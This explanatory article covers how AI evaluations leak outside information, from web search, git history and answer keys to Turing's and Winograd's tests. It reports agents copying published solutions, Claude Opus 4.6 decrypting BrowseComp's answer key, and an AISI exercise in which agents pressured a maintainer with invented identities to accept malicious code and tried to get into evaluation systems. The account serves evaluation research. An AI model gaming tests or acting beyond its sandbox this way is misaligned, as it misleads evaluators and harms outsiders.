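# Isolating AI evaluations from outside information while allowing earlier access to the real world

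## What does it mean to confine an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a task and grades the result. To confine an evaluation is to limit what information can reach the system during the test. An evaluator may cut the system off from the internet, allow it to use a few approved sites, or block only the sources that contain the answers. The system can still use whatever it learned before the test, just as pupils in a school exam hand in their phones but can use what they learned in class.

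Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that evaluators can compare systems. The system under test is usually built around a language model. Developers train such a model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until it predicts text well. A model with no outside connection can still say who wrote *Hamlet*, because training encoded that fact in its weights.

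*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) tested this kind of memory. The model received only a question and had to answer it from its parameters. The paper called this task "closed-book question answering", a term that is still used. Most earlier work on question answering used open-book tests, in which the system may consult sources. Researchers either gave the model an article containing the answer or let it search a collection of documents.

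A closed-book test is easy to enforce when the model can only read a question and write a reply, but harder when the model is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and officials discussed, defines an agent as an AI that plans, works through many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or using the web. An agent's tools are its means of acting. An agent that can run commands on a computer can usually fetch a web page too, even if nobody intended it to, so a closed-book test of an agent needs a physical or software barrier.

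That barrier is normally a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which the system runs during the test. The word comes from computer security, where it means a restriction on what an untrusted program may do and reach. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains this meaning but uses the word more broadly, for a whole bounded and monitored experiment, which may include a robot in a fenced-off work area. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must edit the weights of neural networks, uses tight confinement. The agent sees the task's public files and its own working folder, and it can connect only to the language model that drives it and a local service that handles the weights. The designers also removed the software libraries that run models, because they wanted the agent to work out its edits by analysing the weights rather than by making a change, looking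 at the output and trying again.

### Before and during, in and out

An AI system can encounter the answer to a test question before or during the test. Prior access is contact with the world, through data or a body, before the test begins. It can lead to training contamination, in which the training data contains test questions or answers. Test-time access is contact with the internet, people or the outside world while the test runs. It can lead to search-time contamination, in which the system finds the questions or answers online.

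The two need different remedies. Disconnecting the network doesn't remove an answer that is already in the model's weights. Writing new questions after training has ended keeps their answers out of the weights, but a model with network access can still find them if somebody posts the solutions online. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended. It notes that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

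Information can also flow into an evaluation or out of it, and the two cause different problems. Information that flows in can make the score misleading. Suppose an evaluator takes a real bug from an old version of a program and asks an agent to repair it. The agent finds the current version and copies the repair. The score goes up, but a programmer facing a new bug has no later version to copy from, so the score no longer predicts how well the agent would repair new bugs. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, judges such cases by the evaluator's intent. For measurement, it does not matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong.

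Actions that reach outside an evaluation can harm other people. The clearest case so far is in *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox, which shielded AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so the exercise was not confined even though it was sandboxed.

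The directions are harder to separate in a running test than in theory. During the same exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so information that left one run entered another. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was stuck on a task made impossible by a configuration error and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system.

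The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs per model. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. They also combine web searches for solutions with attacks on systems that were not the target, so they don't measure how often models tried to look up answers.

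Confining an AI evaluation means keeping outside information from entering it. Protecting outsiders from the AI is a separate security problem with its own literature, though a single network block often does both.

### How outside information gets in

Live search is the most obvious channel for outside information. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades what an agent may find there by severity. At the mildest level, the search results contain addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number. At a more serious level, the agent finds the context of the question, which narrows what it has to look for. At the worst level, a page contains both the question and its correct answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer. CAISI found OpenAI's GPT-5 doing roughly this on Cybench, a benchmark built from old hacking competitions in which the contestant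 must find a hidden string of characters. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the right format and submitted what it found.

A connection allowed for a legitimate purpose can also give an agent access to answers. CAISI allowed internet access on one coding benchmark so that agents could install the software their tasks required. OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix.

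Outside information can also come through people. A helper could type in a hint, or an agent with an open connection could write to someone and ask. There is little evidence of models getting test answers this way. The AISI incident shows that the route exists, because the agent sent messages and files to real people, but it did so to get them to run its code, not to get the solution.

Evaluators can also leave answers inside the test environment. Programmers keep a history of every change to a piece of software, and if the history supplied with a task runs past the date of the bug, it may include the fix. CAISI once left a solution string in a configuration file that the agents could open, and the agents found it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting every attempt from a clean environment, because Claude, the company's model, had gained an unfair advantage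 on some internal tests by examining the history of previous attempts. None of these leaks requires an internet connection, so confinement has to cover what is in the test environment as well as its access to the outside.

### One question under four conditions

Prior access and test-time access can each be present or absent, so the same question can be asked under four conditions. An everyday example is the question of when someone last walked on the Moon, which was in December 1972.

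| | No test-time access | Test-time access |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior access to the fact** | The model answers from memory, correctly or not. | The model can remember, look the date up, or do both. A right answer does not show which. |
| **No prior access to the fact** | The model can only guess or admit that it does not know. | The model has to find a page and read it. A right answer reflects searching and reading. |

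The left-hand column is the confined one. Its upper cell is the school examination, with plenty of learning beforehand and no help on the day. What a model learned beforehand can become outdated. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If astronauts land on the Moon again after that date, the model will still say the last landing was in 1972 until someone lets it look up newer information.

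Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, come close to measuring all four cells. They used nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public, so they could search that text and sort questions by whether it contained the answer. (The Moon question is one of theirs, and its answer was in the text.) On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, a model with 1.9 billion parameters and no passage to read gave exactly the right answer 11.4% of the time when the answer was in its training text and 1.5% of the time when it was not. Given a passage containing the answer, the model scored 67.2% on questions whose answers were in its training text. Even with a passage, the models generally did worse when the answer was not in their training text. One of the smallest, with 561 million parameters, scored 8.6% with a passage when the answer was in its training text and 6.9% when it was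 not.

Both kinds of access raise scores, and test-time access raised them far more in this model. However, the researchers gave the model the right passage, which a real search may not find, and a larger model would remember much more. The questions with no answer in the training text may also be harder in themselves, since obscure facts are the most likely to be missing from it.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) built models that fit the lower right-hand cell. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184, and they did the same in the test questions. The models learned English and could reason about a text, but they recalled almost no facts without one. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the models did better than ordinary ones of the same size. On SQuAD, a model with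 1.7 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 53.8%, against 47.7% for its ordinary counterpart. This need not contradict Gu and colleagues' finding that earlier acquaintance helps, because they compared different questions put to one model, while Cohen and colleagues compared two models on the same questions. A model that has never been able to rely on memory may have learned to make better use of the text it is given.

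Even these models had considerable prior access. They still had all the numbers, dates, ordinary vocabulary and general regularities in their text, and the filter missed roughly one name in eight. A system with no earlier contact with the world would not know what "walk" or "Moon" meant, and could not begin to answer the question in any of the four cells. "No prior access" always means no access to some particular thing, which the evaluator has to specify.

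### The telepathy-proof room

Concern about outside information dates back to the best-known test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out, an interrogator questions a person and a machine from another room and must decide which is which. Turing wanted the answers to come by teleprinter, which, like the separate room, limits what reaches the interrogator by hiding looks and voices.

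Later in the paper, Turing considered whether telepathy could give a player outside information. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. In his example, the interrogator holds up playing cards out of sight and asks for the suit of each. A telepathic human might get 130 right out of 400, while the machine, which is guessing, might get 104, close to the 100 expected by chance. The interrogator then identifies the machine for a reason unrelated to the conversation. Turing compared this to a player listening with an ear to the wall while the interrogator talks to himself. His remedy was to put the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

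Turing's concern about telepathy now seems dated, but his reasoning still holds. He identified a channel for outside information, worked out how it would affect the comparison, and closed it to both players. The leak in his example helps the human and hurts the machine, which shows that outside information can distort a result in either direction. He restricted only what happened during the game, and the same paper suggests building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it beforehand.

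Half a century later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three human "foils" by text, spending two hours with each. The foils may not use machine intelligence, whether from an external computer or a brain implant. The computer may include "any form of technology", but no human being and no biological neurons.

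They left the rest to a committee of three, whose primary goal is to devise procedures that prevent cheating, including the choice of equipment and the checks on the proceedings. The published rules don't limit the computer's use of the internet. Read literally, "any form of technology" would allow a search engine, so the committee would have to decide whether looking things up during the conversation is cheating. The later Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in common-sense reasoning, had its own internet rules.

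## What does outside information do to a test score?

An agent can contaminate its own test with an ordinary web search if it opens a page that contains the test question and its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. In one of the paper's logs, Sonar Deep Research, a research agent from the search company Perplexity, worked out an answer, found a copy of the test with a different answer, and submitted that answer instead.

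Such pages exist because researchers publish their benchmarks for others to use, often on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. They can require people to request access, but anyone who gets access can upload an open copy. Han and colleagues' agents found their answers in copies like these. Questions from real exams also circulate on revision sites and forums.

Test questions and their answers can be easy to find online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The researchers ran one web search for the opening of each question and checked only the extracts from the top five results. For 13.8% of the questions, the extracts contained a substantial part of the question's wording and the full text of the correct answer. A short answer could appear in the extracts by chance, but the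 method also missed paraphrased copies.

The effect of training contamination is harder to measure than that of search-time contamination, because the answer comes from the model's weights. An evaluator who suspects search-time contamination can look for the page in the log, block it and ask the question again. There is no comparably easy way to remove a remembered answer from a trained model and retest it. However, search-time contamination can get worse after a model's release, even if the model doesn't change, as more copies of a test appear online.

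A model can earn much of its score from memory, even on a test of searching. BrowseComp asks questions whose answers are meant to be hard to find even with a web browser. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of them without search tools. It may have learned the underlying facts from ordinary pages without ever seeing the test questions. Whether or not it had seen them, its score with search would be a weaker measure of its searching than it seems.

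### How much can found answers add?

A simple model separates what an agent can solve from what it can find. Let *a* be the share of questions that it would solve unaided. Of the remaining questions, let *f* be the share whose answers it finds. The observed score is then

S = a + (1 − a)f

Suppose one agent solves 60% of a test unaided and finds the answers to 10% of the rest. Its score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64. A weaker agent solves 55% unaided but finds the answers to 30% of the rest, so it scores 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.685. The weaker agent scores 4.5 percentage points higher, so a buyer who used the scores to pick the better problem-solver would choose the wrong one.

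Only the term (1 − a)f inflates the score. If an agent looks up an answer it could have worked out, its score stays the same, so the number of lookups can greatly exceed the number of points gained. The gain also shrinks as the agent improves. An agent that solves 97% of a test unaided can gain at most three points, however many answers it finds.

*f* depends on what an agent is willing to do as well as on how well it searches. CAISI points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. An agent that avoids looking for published solutions has a low *f*, and in a leaky test it can score lower than an equally capable agent that looks for them.

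An evaluator with a score S from an open test and a score a from a confined one can estimate *f* as (S − a)/(1 − a). This assumes that the open connection helps the agent only by letting it find answers. An agent may also use the connection to read a manual, and separating that help from copied answers takes a third run that blocks only the answers. Scores also vary a little from run to run, which matters when the gap between S and a is small.

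### Agents that search for facts

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025 on three benchmarks not designed to test search. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. They flagged about 3.4% of questions on HLE, about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

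On HLE, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research scored over 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that figure means percentage points, the effect on the overall HLE score is only about half a point, because few questions were affected. Han and colleagues note that even small differences can matter on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

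Rerunning the same questions also corrected a misleading result on GPQA. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged questions. The leak had seemed harmless before the rerun because the agents had done no better on flagged questions than on the rest.

These rates probably understate the problem for the Perplexity agents, since the detector missed answers on blogs, in papers and elsewhere. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, the agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA than agents with unrestricted search. The later pages had evidently helped, though some may have contained useful information without test answers. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspected that those companies' search tools could not read the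 site's dataset previews. If so, the low rates came from a technical limit that a software update could remove.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026) examined the contents of pages as well as their addresses. It used 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks and mostly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and reasoning can be inspected. A language model judged whether each page contained both the question and its answer. On a sample that people also checked, the model identified 83% of the leaks, with no false positives.

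Leakage varied widely between benchmarks. The agent reached a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, but for fewer than 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. This is probably partly because older exam questions have had more time to spread.

The researchers estimate that outside information inflated scores by up to 4%, with the highest figure coming from 149 biology and chemistry questions in HLE. The agent scored 24.8% on all of these questions, but 20.8% on those for which its searches returned no suspicious address. This comparison is weak because it assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without a suspicious address (90.2%) than on all the questions (87.3%), probably because it searches longer when a question is hard and so comes across more of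 these addresses.

Tracking the agent's answer step by step within a question gives better evidence. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it reached a page containing the solution, and 79% of the time one step later. Some of that rise comes from the scoring, which treated not having answered yet as wrong. Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help.

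In the same study, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Yet it scored only slightly higher with web search (99%) than without (97%). Because it could already answer almost every question without searching, the leaked answers could add at most three points. On a harder test, they could have added far more.

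Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not necessarily keep it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources, found none on MedQA. But it found them for most of a 100-question sample from PubMedQA, because that benchmark's questions come from the research abstracts that Valyu searches.

### Coding agents and the published repair

Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to outside information because many of them reuse real bugs that somebody has already fixed. SWE-bench and its successors give an agent bug reports from public software projects, whose own fixes are usually still online, and run hidden tests to check whether the agent's fix works.

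The repair may also be in the change history supplied with the task, which programmers usually keep in a system called git. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that restoring a project to its state before the repair leaves the later changes in that history unless somebody removes them. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people had checked for fairness, found agents searching those later changes.

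CAISI then searched the records of its own past tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that models succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, the benchmark of old hacking competitions, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI found only six such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench, and two by o3 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the git history, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on.

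The review also covered a different kind of cheating, in which an agent exploits the grading program without using outside information. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular security flaw, at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded in other ways that confinement would not have prevented, such as flooding the server until it crashed.

CAISI also learned that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation was unclear about whether to allow access, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading other evaluators' logs, as it recounts in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Scores reported for the same benchmark had therefore come from different tests. CAISI has since moved its coding evaluations fully offline.

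In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. But SWE-bench Pro had the git-history leak too, and its solutions were also on the web. By May, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the AI company Poolside, reported leaks through git history or web search in all four agent benchmarks it used.

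By then the effect was much larger than in CAISI's old records. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests at Cursor, which makes AI coding software. An automated reviewer read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the git history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had used a retrieved solution.

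In one attempt on a related benchmark, the agent could not reproduce a bug from 2019 because the test environment had a version of the program newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then repeated the tests with the later git history removed and network access limited to sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Both changes contributed to this drop, so it does not measure the effect of restricting the network alone. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

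If all of the drop came from lost answers, the formula gives an *f* of about 0.52 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Composer 2.5. Composer found answers to a slightly smaller share of the tasks it could not solve, but it lost more points because there were many more such tasks.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages, the models' ranking also changed. These are some of the scores Jain reports, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets.

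| Model | Ordinary test | History sealed, network restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary test but 4.5 points lower in the stricter one. It also fell behind GPT-5.4, which had scored almost the same in the ordinary test. Cursor competes with the makers of the other models, but commercial bias is less likely because the result makes its own model, Composer 2.5, look worse.

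Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, while the newer Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 and 14.1 points. Jain concludes that newer and more capable models copy solutions far more often, but the GPT models did not show the same rise. Attempts to copy also became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, so *f* depends on the instructions as well as the model.

The data company Scale AI found a similar pattern while repairing SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so it could evidently do about two-thirds of the copied tasks by itself. The other 114 would have inflated its score on the 731-task test by nearly 16 percentage points.

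Cursor's figures suggest a similar proportion. Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all the tasks using a retrieved solution, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. In both cases, roughly a quarter to a third of the copying raised the score. Dan and colleagues describe the work of a separate team, which blocked the leaks and saw 186 of one model's passes turn into failures. Another 15 results changed from failures to passes, which suggests how much scores vary between runs for other reasons.

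Dan and colleagues corrected or removed faulty tasks, leaving 642, and blocked all network access during the test except to the agents' own language model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks under these conditions, so published solutions could have added at most 0.6 points to its score. With the network open, it had contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of its 642 attempts and downloaded the project it was working on in 25. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, solved 87.2% with the network closed, so it could have gained up to 12.8 points. When the best agents can solve nearly every task, leaked solutions mostly help weaker agents and can hide how far behind they are.

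### The BrowseComp answer key

All these agents found answers that were openly available. But in early 2026, while working on BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it was taking a test, identified which one, and obtained answers from the benchmark's encrypted answer key. Recognising that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, gave the model a reason to look for the key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) lists the case among AI incidents.

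Han and colleagues had warned in August 2025 that more capable agents might get past simple access controls or encryption. Encrypting the answers keeps them out of ordinary search results and stops an agent from copying them by accident, but it is much less effective against an agent that knows what it is looking for. Anthropic also could not disconnect the model from the web, because BrowseComp is meant to measure how well the model uses it.

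The effect on the score was small. According to the list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an improved check found 11 questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways, not all of which involved using the answer key. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The agents got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same check flagged 11 answers by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only five right on the second attempt, and Anthropic lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

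For the tests of single agents, Anthropic instead marked the flagged answers wrong without running the questions again, three for Opus 4.6 and nine for Sonnet 4.6. This is quicker and gives an agent no credit for cheating, but it treats *a* as zero for every flagged question. If Anthropic had done the same with the team of Opus agents, it would have marked the team down for eight questions that it could answer without the leaks.

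## Does common sense have to be learned before the test?

Blocking a website stops an agent from copying an answer from it, but the agent still has everything it learned in training. A very strict evaluator might want to limit that knowledge too, so that the score reflects only what the agent works out during the test. This is difficult because of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share but seldom state, such as that knives cause injuries or that a closed jar keeps its contents in.

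The argument for letting a system learn common sense before the test is that even a simple question depends on many facts it doesn't mention. An evaluator cannot write all of them into the question, and the system cannot look them up during the test because it would already have to know which facts were relevant. Anyone who accepts these claims has to allow the system earlier access to the world, however tightly they isolate the test itself.

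### The stabbed bank teller

Winograd schemas, a type of test question that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, make the unstated facts easy to see. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, gives an example in which a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, followed by the sentence "He was immediately taken to the emergency room." The system has to decide whether "he" is the customer or the teller.

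Nearly everyone sees at once that it is the teller. Morgenstern and colleagues spell out the knowledge a reader uses to reach that answer: a stabbing usually causes a serious wound, a seriously wounded person needs medical care, and emergency rooms treat such injuries. Nothing in the text suggests that the customer is hurt.

If "police station" replaces "emergency room", the answer becomes the customer. The reader now needs facts about policing rather than wounds, namely that stabbing someone is a crime and that the police usually arrest a suspect and take him to the station for questioning.

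This list leaves out other facts, such as that a bank teller is a person, that the second sentence describes a result of the first, and that a victim who had died on the spot would probably have been taken somewhere else. Readers don't consciously go through any of these facts. The claim that simple questions depend on many unstated facts therefore seems sound, at least for human readers. The later history of these questions casts doubt on whether a machine has to use the same facts.

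### Could the test supply the missing facts?

An evaluator could add the missing facts to the question. But a note saying that stabbing victims go to emergency rooms would practically give the answer away, so the question would test only reading. A more general note would leave gaps. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern describe a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of" either steel or styrofoam, and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the ball or the table. They point out that the answer is obvious to adults who know what styrofoam is, but may not be to someone who has barely heard the word. A short definition would help that person, who already knows that hard, heavy things break weak ones. A system that didn't know this would need another note, and probably others to explain the words in that note.

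An evaluator can supply any particular fact, often fairly, but not common sense as a whole. Levesque and colleagues suggested the modest help of publishing every word that would appear in a test, about 500 words for 50 questions, so that developers could prepare.

To look something up, a system first has to judge what is relevant. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (Latapie, 2025) discusses this as the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what matters in a situation and what can be ignored. A system that knew nothing about injuries would have no reason to search for emergency rooms rather than banks or customers. It would also have to understand the pages it found, whose writers assumed the same everyday knowledge.

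This part of the argument is too strong, though, because a program can follow a search procedure without knowing why it works. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2018) considers a school question about the best surface for a roller-skating race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Davis suspects that an AI program would compare how often web pages mention children's races on each surface. The Winograd contest's organisers also expected some entrants to need the internet, and planned to allow them restricted use. But a person with common sense has to devise such a procedure, and it works only on the kinds of question that person had in mind.

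### Why the questions had to be "Google-proof"

Levesque and colleagues wanted to rule out recipes of this kind. Each schema has two versions that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers, and the test uses one chosen at random. A program that always picks the person mentioned first will be right on one version and wrong on the other, so its expected score is 50%.

The questions also had to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably answer them. This ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in a second version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could work out what "they" meant while ignoring the rest of the sentence. The designers also rejected a sentence in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was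 going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

Levesque and colleagues thought a large body of English text would probably not help much with the remaining questions, provided nobody had posted the answers on the web. Their own paper included some schemas with the answers, and Davis put a larger collection online.

At first the questions seemed as hard for machines as the designers had hoped. The only contest took place in 2016, with six systems and 60 pronoun questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best system scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had added specifically for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. According to the challenge's page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers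 awarded no prizes and held no second round.

Language models then learned to answer most of the questions within about two years. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection to 2018, with a score of 57.1%. In May 2019 a model reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. These models had been trained on large amounts of text, and the best had also been trained on similar pronoun questions.

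Some of this improvement may not have come from common sense. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 critique in which Elazar and others attributed it to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the questions and leakage from the training data. When the critics corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. But leaked answers can't explain all of the improvement, because in June 2019 a model scored 89.0% on WNLI, a version whose test questions came from a previously unreleased collection. Some of those questions lacked a matching twin, so other clues may have remained.

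Vid Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's original designers, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade but failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to interpret a pronoun, a machine would have to do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that a prize would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student would find a way to solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

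Part of their objection is that common sense should carry over from one task to another. A trophy too big for one suitcase is also too big for any smaller one, and a robot packing the case needs this fact as much as someone reading about it. A model trained on pronoun questions might use the fact only to answer those questions. This criticism concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, but it still applies to any score based on a single type of question.

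The result partly supports the argument about prior access, because the models answered the questions using only what they had learned before the test. But the Google-proof rule had failed to separate common sense from patterns in text, so a high score didn't show which of the two a model had learned.

### What science exams take for granted

School examiners can take common sense for granted because every pupil has had years of ordinary life. Davis argues that this makes school exams poor tests for machines. Examiners leave out what "any fool knows" because asking a question that everyone will get right is pointless. For example, a watermelon won't fit in a sandwich bag, and folding it won't help, although a piece of it might fit. A program may pass a physics exam without this knowledge, which any person who passes would have.

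Davis went through a 75-question practice paper for the SAT Subject Test in Physics, a discontinued exam that American students could take when applying to university. Only eight questions drew on real-world knowledge, mostly in minor ways. The one that relied on it by far the most describes a passenger on a plane with its window shades down, who holds up a ring on a chain and sees it hang straight towards the floor. To decide whether the plane could be speeding up, the student has to picture the scene and realise that the floor of a plane is parallel to its wings.

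Almost every question on a New York science test for fourth-graders used everyday knowledge, but some of the physics was poor. One question gave the noon temperature on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and asked pupils to predict the next. The expected answer was 54, so a machine that knew how weather behaves might have lost a mark. Davis notes that writing a program that continues the sequence is much easier than writing one that detects that the question is nonsense.

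Davis looked in the papers for evidence that a program needs everyday knowledge to understand the exam questions, and judged that it could pass with very little. He didn't test this on a program, and he was writing before today's language models. Still, an evaluator who wants to know whether any machine has common sense has to ask about it directly. In one of Davis's sample problems, there are a few peanuts in a jar with a tight lid, and Joe shakes the jar and puts it back on the table. In the next problem, the peanuts start out on the table. The system has to say where they are at the end.

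### Turing's child machine

Turing thought a machine would need an education before it could play the imitation game. He said he would be surprised if playing it well took more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people could write a program of that size in fifty years, if they discarded none of their work.

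Alan Turing wanted a faster method than programming an adult mind directly, so he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". As a first guess, he thought teaching the program would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Rewards and punishments could provide only part of the machine's education. If the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil received could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing also wanted to instruct the machine in a language. He didn't think it needed legs, or perhaps even eyes. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions by some means.

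The machine might therefore have years of access to the real world before its confined test. Turing offered this plan as a practical shortcut, and it doesn't prove that common sense has to be taught. But the 2016 Winograd entrants that relied on hand-written knowledge give some support to his preference for learning.

### The case for starting with almost nothing

Other researchers think a good test should assume as little knowledge of the world as possible. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) repeats a common complaint that the Turing test measures humanness rather than intelligence, because it requires a detailed model of what people know and how they think. The paper mentions a human who failed a version of the test because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

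Their alternative, called universal intelligence, measures how well an agent does across all the environments that a computer could simulate. In each one, the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Its overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all environments. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

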